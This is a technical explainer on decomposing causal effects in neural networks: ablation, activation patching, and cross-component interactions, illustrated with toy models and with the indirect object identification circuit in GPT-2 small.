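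Political scientists have encountered this problem in survey experiments. *Disentangling Causal Mechanisms in Conjoint Experiments Using Mediation* (Aklin, Goplerud and colleagues, 2026) discusses experiments in which respondents choose between invented candidates for mayor. If the profile gives a candidate's race but not their party, respondents may infer the party from the race. A common remedy is to run a second experiment that states the party and to treat any drop in the effect of race as the indirect effect through party. Aklin and colleagues point out that the drop mixes the indirect effect with an interaction. In their own experiment, race had a strong indirect effect through party, while political experience had a small indirect effect and a large direct effect. They found that the drop between the two kinds of experiment did not reliably show whether an indirect effect existed.

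If Y is still x + M + 2xM but M is 1 whatever the input, the total effect is 4 − 1 = 3. Since M never changes, patching it in either direction does nothing, and both indirect effects are zero. Holding M at 0 in both runs nevertheless reduces the effect of the input from 3 to 1. The missing 2 is all reference interaction, the part of the input's effect that depends on M being present but not on the input changing M.

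### Ablating an attention head

In a transformer, a component like this one could be a head that writes the same vector into the residual stream for both prompts, when later layers need that vector to process the difference between the prompts. Noising and denoising would both give the head an effect of zero. To find it, a researcher has to *ablate* the head, which means overwriting its activation with a value m* that doesn't depend on the prompt. Common choices for m* are a vector of zeros and the head's average activation over many prompts.

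For a head in the indirect object identification task, the controlled direct effect is the change in logit difference between the three-name prompt and the original prompt when the head is ablated on both. The reference interaction is the further change when the head is instead fixed to its normal output on the three-name prompt. The mediated interaction and pure indirect effect come from the change in the head's output between the prompts, and can be computed from only the four runs without ablation.

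Many studies ablate a head only on the clean prompt and report the drop, Y(a) − Y(a, m*). This drop isn't one of the four parts or any sum of them:

Y(a) − Y(a, m*) = portion eliminated + [Y(a′) − Y(a′, m*)]

6 = 5 + 1

The bracketed term is the drop that ablation would cause on the corrupted prompt. Ablating a head that raises the logit of "Mary" by the same amount on every prompt would cause a drop, even though the head contributes nothing to the difference between the two prompts. Subtracting the corrupted prompt's drop removes this constant contribution.

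If the researcher sets m* to the head's activation on the corrupted prompt, the reference interaction is zero and three parts remain. Vaidyanathan and colleagues use this decomposition, so their m* differs from pair to pair. Setting m* to the average corrupted activation over the whole dataset isn't equivalent. In the linear model, if b₀ varies between pairs and c₃ doesn't, the reference interaction c₃(b₀ − m*) then averages to zero over the dataset but is nonzero for most individual pairs. If the later layers respond nonlinearly to M, even the average can be nonzero.

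Vig and colleagues measured total, direct and indirect effects, and Vaidyanathan and colleagues added the mediated interaction. Neither decomposition includes a reference interaction, and it is unclear whether anyone has measured all four parts for a component of a neural network. Doing so would take a modest amount of compute. For one prompt pair in GPT-2 small, measuring the direct effect, indirect effect and mediated interaction for all 144 heads takes 290 runs: two ordinary runs, plus two patched runs per head. Measuring all four parts adds two ablated runs per head, for a total of 578.

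### How much depends on the reference?

No mathematical rule fixes m*, so the reference interaction arguably depends as much on the researcher's choice as on the network. In the table of reference values above, the same network had a reference interaction of 2, 0 or −2. But the choice of m* affects only how the pure direct effect is divided between the controlled direct effect and the reference interaction. The pure direct effect as a whole, the pure indirect effect and the mediated interaction stay the same.

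The research question often suggests which reference value m* to use. Zero ablation deletes the head's term from the sum that makes up the residual stream, so it suits an engineer who wants to know how the network would respond to a change of prompt without that head. The corrupted activation suits a study of what differs between two prompts, and makes the fourth part unnecessary. When neither choice is compelling, a researcher can report the controlled direct effect at several values of m*. The effect would be the same at all of them if there were no interaction, so any variation is evidence of one. In the linear model, the effect changes by c₃ for each unit of m*.

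The drop from ablating the clean prompt alone, however, depends on m* even in a linear network, because a reference further from the clean activation produces a larger change. This may partly explain why evaluations of circuits vary a good deal with the method of ablation, a problem that Vaidyanathan and colleagues mention.

A more serious objection is that m* may be an activation that no input produces. If a head writes one of two very different vectors depending on the prompt, their average lies between them and may match no prompt. The later layers then receive something they never encountered in training, and the controlled direct effect may reflect their response to a strange input more than the role of the head. Setting m* to zero has the same problem if the head never writes a vector close to zero. The two patched runs are also unnatural, since they combine activations from different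 prompts, but each activation comes from a real prompt. The three parts that don't need the reference activation are therefore more trustworthy when that activation is in doubt.

Reporting the parts in logits avoids two problems that arise when they are expressed as percentages of the total effect. Percentages work for the training programme, where they are about 43%, 26%, 23% and 8%. But they can also be negative, as in the earlier model where the parts exceeded the whole, with M = 1 + x and Y = 4x + 3M − 2xM. For m* = 0, the controlled direct effect is 4, the reference and mediated interactions are both −2, and the pure indirect effect is 3. As shares of the total effect of 3, these are 133%, −67%, −67% and 100%. The arithmetic is correct, but −67% can't be read as a portion of the total. The percentages also grow without limit as the positive and negative parts come closer to cancelling.

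### Interaction and mechanism

Ikram and VanderWeele describe biological processes that would produce a mediated interaction. They compare a total effect that is entirely mediated interaction with one that is entirely pure indirect effect, in cases where every variable is either present or absent and none prevents another. In both, the exposure has to cause the mediator and cannot affect the outcome without it. When the effect is purely indirect, the mediator can produce the outcome after the exposure has gone, but in a mediated interaction the exposure must still be present.

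Their example of mediated interaction is reversible damage. Acid reflux inflames the oesophagus, and the inflammation can lead to cancer while the reflux continues, but it heals if the reflux stops. Irreversible damage is an example of pure mediation, as when radiation damages the gonads and causes infertility even after the exposure has ended. They suggest the same risk factor might act through mediated interaction at low doses and pure mediation at high ones.

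In prion diseases such as Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, unstable proteins in the brain (the exposure) produce a first misfolded protein (the mediator), which acts as a template that makes the others misfold in a chain reaction. The first misfolded protein does little harm without unstable proteins to convert. If the first misfolded protein comes from outside the body, Ikram and VanderWeele count the chain reaction as reference interaction, because the exposure did not cause the mediator. Their third example is the clownfish. All clownfish are born male, and one adult in a group becomes female. The group of males (the exposure) produces the female (the mediator), but offspring require both.

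In these examples we know the mechanism beforehand and can derive the interaction from it. Inferring a mechanism from a measured interaction is much harder. *Causation, mediation and explanation* notes that VanderWeele's book distinguishes statistical interaction from mechanistic interaction and from "biological" or "functional" interaction. The four parts are statistical in this sense because they compare outputs without examining how the system produced them.

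Two networks can compute different functions and still have the same four parts. Let r be what the bypass carries and h what the component adds, both 0 on the corrupted input and 1 on the clean one. Suppose one network multiplies the two signals together, computing Y = r + h + 2rh, and another squares their sum, computing Y = (r + h)². Both give 4 for the clean run, 0 for the corrupted run and 1 for each patched run. With m* = 0, the four parts are 1, 0, 2 and 1 in both cases. The outputs differ when h is set to 2 with r at 1, where the first network gives 7 and the second gives 9. To learn the mechanism in a real network, a researcher has to try other values of M or examine the components that read from it.

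### What epidemiologists must assume

A researcher who studies people can't produce most of these runs and has to estimate the parts from averages. VanderWeele's decomposition needs four assumptions for this, given whatever background variables the study has measured. In the aspirin example they are:

- Nothing unmeasured influences both who gets the drug and who recovers.
- Nothing unmeasured influences both how much aspirin patients take and whether they recover.
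- Nothing unmeasured influences both who gets the drug and how much aspirin they take.
- The drug doesn't affect anything that in turn influences both aspirin use and recovery.

Randomising the drug rules out common causes of the drug and any other variable, but not common causes of aspirin and recovery. The controlled direct effect is the easiest part to estimate because it requires only the first two assumptions on the list. Separating the other three parts requires all four assumptions.

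The last assumption is the most troublesome, and Pearl's example may well violate it. If the headaches the drug causes also slow recovery, say by disturbing sleep, they affect both aspirin use and recovery. Calculating the pure indirect effect would require a patient who has the headaches when deciding how much aspirin to take but doesn't have them when recovering.

A transformer violates this assumption at every component. The stream that enters a layer depends on the prompt, supplies the input to each head, and also passes around the head through the residual connection. Causal inference researchers call such a variable a *recanting witness*, and Vaidyanathan and colleagues point out that the residual stream's design guarantees one for every mediator. Without further assumptions, researchers can't recover the pure indirect effect just by observing a transformer on ordinary text or changing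 its prompts. Patching solves the problem by giving the head one version of the stream and the bypass another, which researchers can't do with a patient.

The remaining assumptions are also unnecessary for a network. The experimenter chooses the prompt and sets the activation, so no hidden common cause can affect either. Epidemiologists also usually fit regression models, which must have the right form. *Guide to Decomposition of Causal Effects Into Mediation, Interaction, and Direct Effects* warns that traditional approaches, such as multiplying coefficients, assume there is no interaction and can't handle nonlinear effects. With a network, the experimenter can run the network itself instead of fitting a model of it. Even the technical assumption of *composition*, that Y(a) equals Y(a, M(a)), can be checked by overwriting a head's activation with the same activation. The output should stay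 the same, and if it doesn't, the patching code has a bug.

Researchers can still reintroduce one of the epidemiologists' difficulties by multiplying averages. The calculation for the training programme multiplied an average change in homework by an average benefit from homework. Fu explains that the average of a product equals the product of the averages only if the two quantities are uncorrelated. Suppose that in half of a set of prompt pairs M changes by 2 but has no effect on the output, and that in the other half M doesn't change but would add 2 to the output for each unit of change. Both averages are 1, so multiplying them gives an indirect effect of 1, although the indirect effect is zero in every pair. Running the network on each pair and then averaging the outputs gives the correct answer of zero.

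## Why can the effects of many components sum to more or less than the total?

The decompositions so far concern one component and its bypass, but researchers usually want to know about sets of components. Adding up the effects of patching components one at a time can give the wrong total for the set, as Vaidyanathan and colleagues report for GPT-2 small. Given "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", the model should continue with a number above 32. They scored it by the mean logit of the two-digit endings above 32 minus the mean logit of the others. Ablating one early MLP, MLP1, lowered the score by 0.374, and ablating the next, MLP2, lowered it by 0.517. These effects sum to 0.891, but ablating both together lowered the score by 1.107.

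In other cases the sum is too large. The mismatch has several possible causes, and some of them arise even in a linear network.

### An identity for sets of components

Let N(S) be the output when the network runs on the clean input with every component in the set S patched to its corrupted value. When S is empty, nothing is patched, so N(∅) = Y(a). The joint noising effect of S is the drop N(∅) − N(S). If S has one member, this is that component's total indirect effect.

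For two components A and B, the *cross-component interaction* is the joint effect minus the two single effects:

xINT(A, B) = [N(∅) − N(A, B)] − [N(∅) − N(A)] − [N(∅) − N(B)]

= N(A) + N(B) − N(A, B) − N(∅)

The joint effect therefore equals the two single effects plus the interaction. Rearranging the interaction's four terms gives [N(A) − N(A, B)] − [N(∅) − N(B)], the effect of corrupting B after A is already corrupted, minus the effect of corrupting B alone. If the interaction is negative, each component matters less once the other is corrupted, and the single effects sum to more than the joint effect (a surplus). If it is positive, each matters more, and the single effects sum to less (a shortfall). For the two MLPs, the interaction is 1.107 − 0.891 = +0.216.

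With three components, the joint effect can contain something that no pair accounts for. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove a general version for any set C:

joint noising effect of C = sum of the single effects + sum of xINT(T) over every subset T of C with two or more members

xINT(T) = −Σ (−1)^(|T| − |R|) N(R), summed over every subset R of T

Here |T| is the number of components in T. The identity follows from summing the formula for xINT over every non-empty subset T of C. When T has one member, the formula gives that component's single effect. Each N(R) appears once for every T that contains R, and its sign flips with each component added to T. If R is non-empty and leaves out k members of C, the coefficients of N(R) add up to −(1 − 1)^k, which is zero whenever k is at least 1. N(C) remains because it appears only once, when T = C. N(∅) remains because the sum skips the empty T, whose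 term would have cancelled it. The total is therefore N(∅) − N(C), the joint effect.

Like the three-way decomposition, this identity holds for any network, but the number of terms can become unmanageable. The 26 heads of the IOI circuit form 325 pairs, and the full expansion has 67,108,837 interaction terms.

The joint effect may also differ from the total effect, because some of the input's influence can go around the whole set. Treating C as one large mediator gives

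total effect = pure direct effect around C + single noising effects + cross-component interactions

Denoising has an expansion of the same form. Let D(S) be the output when the network runs on the corrupted input and every component in S takes its clean value. The joint denoising effect is D(S) − D(∅), and the interaction is the joint effect minus the effects of smaller subsets. Noising and denoising can give interactions of different sizes and signs.

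### Components in series

Suppose the input reaches the output through a chain, x → h₁ → h₂ → y, with

h₁ = 2x, h₂ = 3h₁, y = h₂

When x goes from 0 to 1, y goes from 0 to 6. Corrupting h₁ sets it to 0, which also brings h₂ and y to 0, so h₁ has an effect of 6. Corrupting h₂ also brings y to 0, so its effect is 6 too. The two effects sum to 12, twice the total effect of 6. Corrupting both components lowers y by only 6, so the cross-component interaction is 6 − 12 = −6.

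Denoising gives the same numbers. Neither component interacts with its bypass, and the chain contains no nonlinear function. The effects sum to more than the total because the same 6 units pass through both components and are counted twice, just as closing either of two valves on a pipe stops the whole flow.

A general rule for linear networks follows from tracing paths. The effect of a path from input to output is the change in x multiplied by every weight along the way, and the total effect is the sum over all paths. Patching a component M changes M by the sum over all paths from the input to M, and each unit of that change affects the output by the sum over all paths from M onward. Multiplying these two sums gives one term for each complete path through M, so M's effect is the sum of the effects of the paths that contain it. Write e(p) for the effect of path p and n(p) for the number of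 counted components on it. Then

sum of single effects = Σ n(p) e(p), over all paths

joint effect = Σ e(p), over paths with n(p) of at least 1

total effect = Σ e(p), over all paths

In a small network with residual connections, the effects of the components can sum to more than, less than or exactly the total. Let h₁ = x, s = x + h₁, h₂ = s and y = s + h₂, with x again going from 0 to 1.

| Path | Effect e(p) | Counted components n(p) | n(p) e(p) |
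|---|---|---|---|
| x → y | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| x → h₁ → y | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x → h₂ → y | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x → h₁ → h₂ → y | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Sum | 4 | | 4 |

The single effects of h₁ and h₂ are 2 each. They add up to the total effect of 4 only by coincidence, because the sum counts one path twice and leaves out another of the same size. The joint effect of the two components is 3.

In a linear network, the sum must equal the total if every path contains exactly one counted component. The heads in a transformer layer and the residual connection around them form such a set, provided that patching the residual connection changes only the term x in z = x + h₁(x) + … and not the heads' input. Heads from different layers don't, because information can pass through one and then another. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe components that together restore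 a behaviour under denoising as a "cross-section" of the circuit. This is a weaker condition, because a cross-section can include a component on every path and still have two on the same path.

### Both needed, or either one enough

A surplus or shortfall can also come from the way that later layers combine two components in parallel. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, demonstrate this with a one-layer transformer that has two heads. Each head contributes 1 when intact and 0 when corrupted. A ReLU, a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0, then combines the contributions in one of two ways:

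AND: y = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − 1)

OR: y = 1 − ReLU(1 − h₁ − h₂)

In the AND version, y is 1 only if both heads are intact. Corrupting either one lowers y from 1 to 0, so the noising effects sum to 2, which is 1 more than the total effect. If both heads start out corrupted, restoring just one leaves y at 0, so the denoising effects sum to 0, which is 1 less than the total effect.

The OR version gives 1 if at least one head is intact. Corrupting one head doesn't change y, because the other is enough, so the noising effects sum to 0. When both heads are corrupted, restoring either one raises y to 1, so the denoising effects sum to 2. Heimersheim and Nanda had earlier described this reversal and concluded that researchers can find both inputs of an AND by noising and both inputs of an OR by denoising.

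The surplus in one direction equals the shortfall in the other for any two parallel components that together carry the whole effect. Corrupting h₁ in the clean run leaves h₁ corrupted and h₂ clean, and so does restoring h₂ in the corrupted run. Hence N(h₁) = D(h₂) and N(h₂) = D(h₁). Adding all four single effects then gives

[2Y(a) − N(h₁) − N(h₂)] + [D(h₁) + D(h₂) − 2Y(a′)] = 2 × total effect

The AND gives 2 + 0 = 2 and the OR gives 0 + 2 = 2. The linear chain gives 12 + 12 = 24, four times its total, because corrupting h₁ in the chain also changes h₂ and the two runs no longer match.

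Swapping the clean and corrupted prompts also turns an AND into an OR. If both heads must be intact to produce "Mary", corrupting either one is enough to lose "Mary".

With more than two redundant components, even patching every pair can miss the redundancy. Suppose y is 1 if at least one of three heads is intact, and 0 otherwise. Corrupting any one or two of the heads doesn't change y, so all the single effects and pairwise interactions are zero. Corrupting all three lowers y by 1, and this effect is entirely a three-way interaction. Testing all 10,296 pairs of heads in GPT-2 small is feasible, but there are 487,344 triples.

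A circuit can combine components in series with an AND. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies the word "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer raises the logit of "Prize" when both words are present there. The corrupted prompt consists of random words. If the score is 1 for "Prize" and 0 otherwise, noising either the head or the neuron has an effect of 1. Under denoising, restoring the neuron is enough to produce "Prize", but restoring the head is not, because "Peace" is still missing from the prompt. The two effects therefore sum to 2 under noising and 1 under denoising, while the total effect is 1. Counting the embeddings of the two words as components too raises the noising sum to 4 and leaves the denoising sum at 1.

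### Components that oppose or compensate

Let h₁ = 5x, h₂ = 3x and y = h₁ − h₂. The total effect is 2, and the single effects are +5 and −3 in both directions, which sum exactly to the total. But someone who lists only the helpful components finds just h₁, which accounts for 250% of the total.

Real models contain components that lower the score on a task. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that a researcher who finds half of the helpful components and none of the harmful ones may seem to have explained all of the model's performance, or more than all. One proposed remedy is to measure any change in the model's output, whether it helps or harms. This penalises a circuit for leaving out harmful components, but also counts changes unrelated to the task. Heimersheim and Nanda consider the problem unsolved.

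Opposition becomes harder to detect when one component responds to another. In some models, ablating a head makes a backup head in a later layer do more, and Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which the backup made up about 70% of the loss. A linear network can do the same:

A = x, B = x − 0.7A, y = A + B

On the clean input, A is 1, B is 0.3 and y is 1.3. Corrupting A removes 1 from y but raises B from 0.3 to 1, so y falls by only 0.3. Corrupting B also lowers y by 0.3. The two effects sum to 0.6, less than half of the 1.3 lost when both are corrupted.

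Heimersheim and Nanda suggest thinking of backup heads as OR gates, but this network resembles an OR gate only under noising. Under denoising, restoring A in the corrupted run makes B fall to −0.7, so y rises by only 0.3. Restoring B also raises y by 0.3, so the separate effects sum to less than the total under denoising as well as noising. By the path-counting rule, this happens because the sum counts the path through both components twice, and that path has an effect of −0.7. Real backup heads may behave like an OR gate, like this network, or somewhere in between.

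### Inferring a cause from the sums

In each network below, the two components together account for the whole effect. The fifth row is the Nobel circuit, counting only the head and the neuron. The AND and OR rows follow Heimersheim and Nanda and use numbers from Chen and colleagues' toy model. The additive row also comes from that model, but with the second head's contribution raised to 1.5.

| Structure | Total | Noising sum | Denoising sum |
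|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 2.5 | 1 + 1.5 = 2.5 | 1 + 1.5 = 2.5 |
| Linear chain | 6 | 6 + 6 = 12 | 6 + 6 = 12 |
| AND | 1 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| OR | 1 | 0 + 0 = 0 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| Chain that also needs the bypass | 1 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| Opposing components | 2 | 5 − 3 = 2 | 5 − 3 = 2 |
| Linear backup | 1.3 | 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6 | 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6 |

Three of these structures can produce a surplus under noising. If every weight in the linear chain were 1, the chain and the AND would both output 1 with nothing patched and 0 with h₁, h₂ or both corrupted. They would therefore have the same single effects, joint effect and interaction of −1, even though in the chain h₂ only passes on what h₁ supplies, while in the AND the two heads work independently and a later function requires both.

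Denoising distinguishes the chain from the AND, because the effects sum to 2 for the chain and 0 for the AND. Corrupting h₁ while holding h₂ at its clean value also distinguishes them. The chain's output doesn't change, because h₁ acts only through h₂, but the AND's output still falls to 0. This test is a simple case of *path patching*, in which a patch to one component reaches only a chosen later component or the output. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend path patching to resolve a similar ambiguity, where components A and B both matter, but A may act only through B or may act directly on the output while B reads from A and boosts the signal.

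The early MLPs in the year task show more than one cause at work in the same model. An earlier analysis had described MLP0 to MLP3 as a chain, in which each one relies on those before it, except that MLP2 doesn't rely on MLP1. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured the cross-component interaction of each pair by ablation:

| | MLP1 | MLP2 | MLP3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP0 | −0.286 | −0.391 | −0.361 |
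| MLP1 | | +0.216 | −0.039 |
| MLP2 | | | +0.134 |

The negative values fit the chain, since ablating an MLP removes part of what the later ones need, but the positive values don't fit it. Vaidyanathan and colleagues conclude that MLP2 partly compensates for MLP1 and MLP3 because its function overlaps with theirs. But all the ablations started from the clean run, so they can't distinguish an OR from the linear kind of backup. Denoising the same pairs would help distinguish the two.

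An interaction near zero is also ambiguous. The interaction of −0.039 between MLP1 and MLP3 could mean that they barely depend on each other, or that a dependence and an overlap nearly cancel. For a whole circuit, the difference between the total effect and the sum of the single effects combines many such pairwise interactions with higher-order terms.

### Looking for gates in GPT-2

Chen and colleagues classify the connections in a circuit by comparing the results of noising and denoising. They patch *edges*, meaning what one component passes to another, and group the edges that enter the same component. A path can enter that component by only one of these edges, so a chain isn't counted twice within a group. They run a circuit-finding algorithm once with noising and once with denoising. Edges that appear only in the noising circuit are classified as AND, those that appear only in the denoising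 circuit as OR, and those that appear in both as ADDER, their name for contributions that add.

They tested this classification in GPT-2 small on the IOI task by removing one or two edges of the same type from a receiver, repeating this 30 times for each receiver. For AND edges, removing two changed the output about as much as removing one. Removing a single OR edge had little effect. Removing two ADDER edges changed the output considerably more than removing one.

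The AND result is the most informative, because edges were classified only by their individual effects, which did not guarantee the effect of two together. The OR result partly follows from the definition, since an edge counts as OR only if the noising search left it out. The ADDER result is weaker than it looks because Chen and colleagues measured changes with the KL divergence. This measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and it grows roughly with the square of a small change in the logits. Two edges whose effects on the logits add exactly would therefore change the KL divergence by about four times as much as one.

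The classification also depends on how many edges each search keeps. If the noising circuit is much larger than the denoising circuit, many ADDER edges appear only in the noising circuit and are mistaken for AND edges. Chen and colleagues therefore keep the two circuits at about the same size, which they found reduced such errors. Even then, the proportions of the edge types depend on the search algorithm as well as the network. A greedy search, which removes edges one at a time and keeps those whose removal does too much damage, found nearly equal numbers of all three types. An algorithm that learns which edges to keep found mostly ADDER edges.

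Redundancy also makes the circuits arbitrary. When a greedy search that uses noising reaches an OR gate, it removes the first edge without loss and then has to keep the second, so the search order determines which one remains. Chen and colleagues measured this arbitrariness by extracting 30 circuits with different random seeds and counting the edges on which pairs of circuits disagreed. For IOI circuits of 5,000 edges, greedy search with noising alone produced 127 more disagreements on average than the same search with both directions combined. For the algorithm that learns which edges to keep, the difference was about 510. For a method that scores each edge while leaving all the others intact, it was only 14.5. This method is more consistent partly because it gives every OR edge a score near zero and misses them all.

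Removing the circuits found using both directions did more damage, which suggests that these circuits contained more of the redundant parts. But they reproduced the model's behaviour only about as well as the noising circuits did. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this makes a practical advantage hard to demonstrate, and describe their contribution as mainly theoretical.

### When the sum comes close

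Vig and colleagues compared summed and joint effects for attention heads in several sizes of GPT-2. One of their prompts was "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", and the edit changed "she" to "he". They measured the probability of the continuation "was screaming", which fits the farmer, divided by that of "was caring", which fits the nurse. They patched each head's attention weights from the pronoun to the words before it, first one head at a time and then all heads together. The effects were again pure indirect effects.

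The sum of the heads' single effects differed from their joint effect by 0.7% to 11.3% of the joint effect, depending on the model. Vig and colleagues concluded that the heads work mostly independently and capture different aspects of gender bias. The same study found a far larger gap for neurons.

Independent heads would produce a close match, but so could interactions that cancel. For example, if a network's output is the sum of a linear chain with weights of 1 and an AND, the total effect is 2. Under denoising, the chain's two components have effects of 1 each and the AND's two inputs have effects of 0, so the four effects sum to exactly 2 even though neither pair is additive. Under noising, all four effects are 1, and the sum is 4. Vig and colleagues report the summed and joint effects only for denoising, so their totals can't rule out this kind of cancellation.

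The prompts also limited interaction. Vaidyanathan and colleagues point out that changing a single pronoun moves the activations only slightly, and they use this to explain why individual heads barely interacted with their bypasses in the same experiment. The same reasoning applies to interactions between heads that come from nonlinear functions, but not to double counting along a chain, which is the same fraction of the total however small the change.

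Most heads contributed little to the joint effect and many reduced it, even though the sums nearly matched the totals. In GPT-2 small, patching only 10 well-chosen heads had as large an effect as patching all 144.

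## What do the interactions show about how GPT-2 computes?

The circuit for indirect object identification (IOI) is a good test of whether interactions reveal mechanisms, because Wang and colleagues had already used other methods to work out what its 26 heads do. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured the interactions four years later.

### The seven groups of heads

According to Wang and colleagues, GPT-2 small finds the names in the prompt, discards the repeated one and outputs the other. In the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", two *previous token heads* copy information about the first "John" onto the next word, "went". At the second "John", three *duplicate token heads* attend to the first and record its position. Four *induction heads* get the same position by attending to "went" and using the information the previous token heads copied there.

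The remaining steps take place at the final word, "to". Four *S-inhibition heads* (S stands for the subject, John) read the record from the second "John" and make three *name movers* attend less to "John" and more to "Mary". A name mover copies whichever name it attends to into the output. Two *negative name movers* instead lower the logit of the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues speculated that this hedging limits the model's loss when its prediction is wrong.

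They found the eight *backup name movers* unexpectedly. Knocking out all three name movers lowered the logit difference by only 5%, so they searched the model with those heads knocked out for other heads that directly affected the logits, and labelled the eight strongest as backups.

### Adding up the circuit

Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured every head on 1,000 prompt pairs, with a three-name prompt as the baseline. The table shows the sum of the heads' mean values within each group, in logits. These sums don't appear in the paper.

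| Group | Heads | Pure indirect effect | Mediated interaction | Total indirect effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2 | −0.01 | +0.52 | +0.51 |
| Duplicate token | 3 | −0.15 | +1.05 | +0.90 |
| Induction | 4 | +0.03 | +1.98 | +2.01 |
| S-inhibition | 4 | +0.56 | +3.11 | +3.67 |
| Name movers | 3 | +4.48 | −4.28 | +0.20 |
| Backup name movers | 8 | +1.07 | −0.62 | +0.45 |
| Negative name movers | 2 | −2.46 | +0.39 | −2.08 |
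| All 26 | 26 | +3.51 | +2.15 | +5.66 |

The single noising effects of the 26 heads (the last column) sum to 5.66. Corrupting all 26 in the same run lowers the logit difference by 4.75, and corrupting all 144 heads lowers it by only 3.68. The 21 positive noising effects sum to 8.59, and the other five sum to −2.93.

The figure of 3.68 should also be the total effect of changing the prompt, although Vaidyanathan and colleagues don't say so. Both prompts in a pair follow the same template, so they end with the same word at the same position, and only attention heads can bring information about the names to that position. If every head has its corrupted output, the stream at the final word starts with the same vector as in the corrupted run and receives the same additions from the heads. Each MLP there therefore gets the same input and returns the same output, so the final score is Y(a′).

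Wang and colleagues' mean logit difference of 3.56 supports this inference. A three-name prompt contains neither "Mary" nor "John", so its score should average about zero, and the total effect should be close to the clean score. The 95% confidence interval for the 3.68 is 3.53 to 3.83.

The individual effects of the 21 helpful heads therefore add up to more than twice the total effect. The individual effects of all 26 heads add up to about one and a half times the total effect, and exceed the heads' joint effect by 0.91.

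These comparisons are valid only if all the figures come from patching the same positions. Vaidyanathan and colleagues say they patched every head at all positions in the joint runs, but don't specify the positions for the single-head values. They probably used all positions there too, because they rank all 144 heads by one procedure and find large effects both for heads that work at the second "John" and for heads that work at the final word. If they didn't, part of the 0.91 surplus would come from the difference in positions.

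The pure indirect effects sum to 3.51, close to the total effect. A researcher who checked only this sum might conclude that the circuit was fully explained and that the nine previous token, duplicate token and induction heads contributed nothing.

### Heads that depend on the rest of the circuit

The most important of those nine is induction head L5H5. Its pure indirect effect is +0.020 and its mediated interaction is +1.062, so its noising effect is 1.082, the second largest in the model. The S-inhibition head L8H6 has the largest noising effect, 1.214, and a pure indirect effect of −0.021.

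One reason such pure effects are near zero is that the corrupted prompt has no "Mary" for the name movers to copy. Even if L5H5's output changed their attention completely, they could only copy Alice, Tom or Peter, and the score compares "Mary" with "John". Vaidyanathan and colleagues attribute the near-zero effects to the lack of a repeated name in the corrupted prompt. That explanation is less direct, because denoising overwrites L5H5's output with its clean value, so the output doesn't depend on whether the corrupted prompt repeats a name.

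In the clean run, L5H5 and the S-inhibition heads influence how much attention goes to each name, and the bypass carries the names. The output depends on the product of the two, as in the earlier example of an attention weight multiplied by a value, so this mechanism should produce a positive interaction.

The result also depends on what the prompts have in common. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that when the corrupted prompt swaps the two names throughout, so that "Mary" is repeated where "John" was, the interactions nearly disappear and none of the four induction heads ranks among the top 26 under noising. An earlier experiment by Wang and colleagues suggests why. They patched the induction and duplicate token heads with outputs from prompts that repeated a different name in the same place. The effect was less than 8% of the drop from patching the S-inhibition heads, compared with at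 least 88% when they changed the position signal instead. The induction and duplicate token heads mainly transmit a position, and swapping the names leaves the position unchanged.

### Heads in series

Vaidyanathan and colleagues also measured the cross-component interaction between each S-inhibition head and each of the nine heads that feed into it. All 36 interactions are negative, ranging from −0.004 to −0.503, and every 95% confidence interval excludes zero. The strongest is between L8H6 and L5H5. Corrupting L8H6 reduces the effect of L5H5 from 1.08 to 0.58, because part of L5H5's influence passes through L8H6.

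The signs of the interactions are consistent with components in series, but also with parallel components that a later layer requires together. The evidence for the order of the heads comes from Wang and colleagues' path patching, which traced information from the earlier heads into the S-inhibition heads.

The eight interactions between S-inhibition heads and negative name movers are all positive. Corrupting L8H6 halves the harm done by the negative name movers, from −1.25 to −0.62 for L10H7 and from −0.83 to −0.41 for L11H10. The S-inhibition heads apparently direct the negative name movers to "Mary" too, so they strengthen the heads that work against the right answer as well as those that produce it.

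These published interactions sum to −3.49 for the 36 pairs and +2.62 for the eight, a net −0.87. The interactions among all 26 heads, including the other 281 pairs and every larger subset, sum to 4.75 − 5.66 = −0.91. The remaining interactions therefore add only about −0.04, although some are among the largest in the circuit, so they must nearly cancel.

### Why removing the best name mover costs so little

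For name mover L9H9, an interaction of −2.281 cuts the effect from 2.575 under denoising to 0.294 under noising. L9H6, another name mover, has a pure effect of +1.085 and an interaction of −1.558. Its noising effect is therefore −0.473, the third lowest of all 144 heads, so a researcher using noising would classify L9H6 as harmful even though it is one of the three heads that output the answer.

The negative name movers could cause much of this interaction. In *copy suppression*, a head finds a word the model is already about to predict and lowers its logit. *Copy Suppression* (2023) replaced what the two negative heads receive from the name movers with an activation from a three-name prompt. The heads had attended more to "Mary" than to "John", but now attended to both almost equally, with a mean difference in attention of 0.08 for L10H7 and 0.0006 for L11H10.

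Corrupting a name mover in the clean run therefore removes support for "Mary" and also weakens the opposition to it. In the denoising run, the negative heads cannot oppose "Mary" in this way because the name isn't in the prompt for them to attend to, so inserting L9H9's clean output has its full effect. This would make the interaction negative even if no other head took over L9H9's role.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues' group measurements support this explanation. The table gives a head's noising effect when another component is clean and when that component is corrupted. The difference between the two effects is the cross-component interaction. Some entries are sums or differences of their published values.

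| Head | Other component | Effect, other clean | Effect, other corrupted | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L10H7 (negative) | three name movers | −1.25 | +0.27 | +1.52 |
| L11H2 (backup) | three name movers | −0.36 | +0.24 | +0.60 |
| L10H2 (backup) | three name movers | +0.05 | +0.31 | +0.26 |
| L10H10 (backup) | three name movers | +0.11 | +0.10 | −0.02 |
| L10H7 (negative) | L8H6 | −1.25 | −0.62 | +0.63 |
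| L5H5 (induction) | L8H6 | +1.08 | +0.58 | −0.50 |

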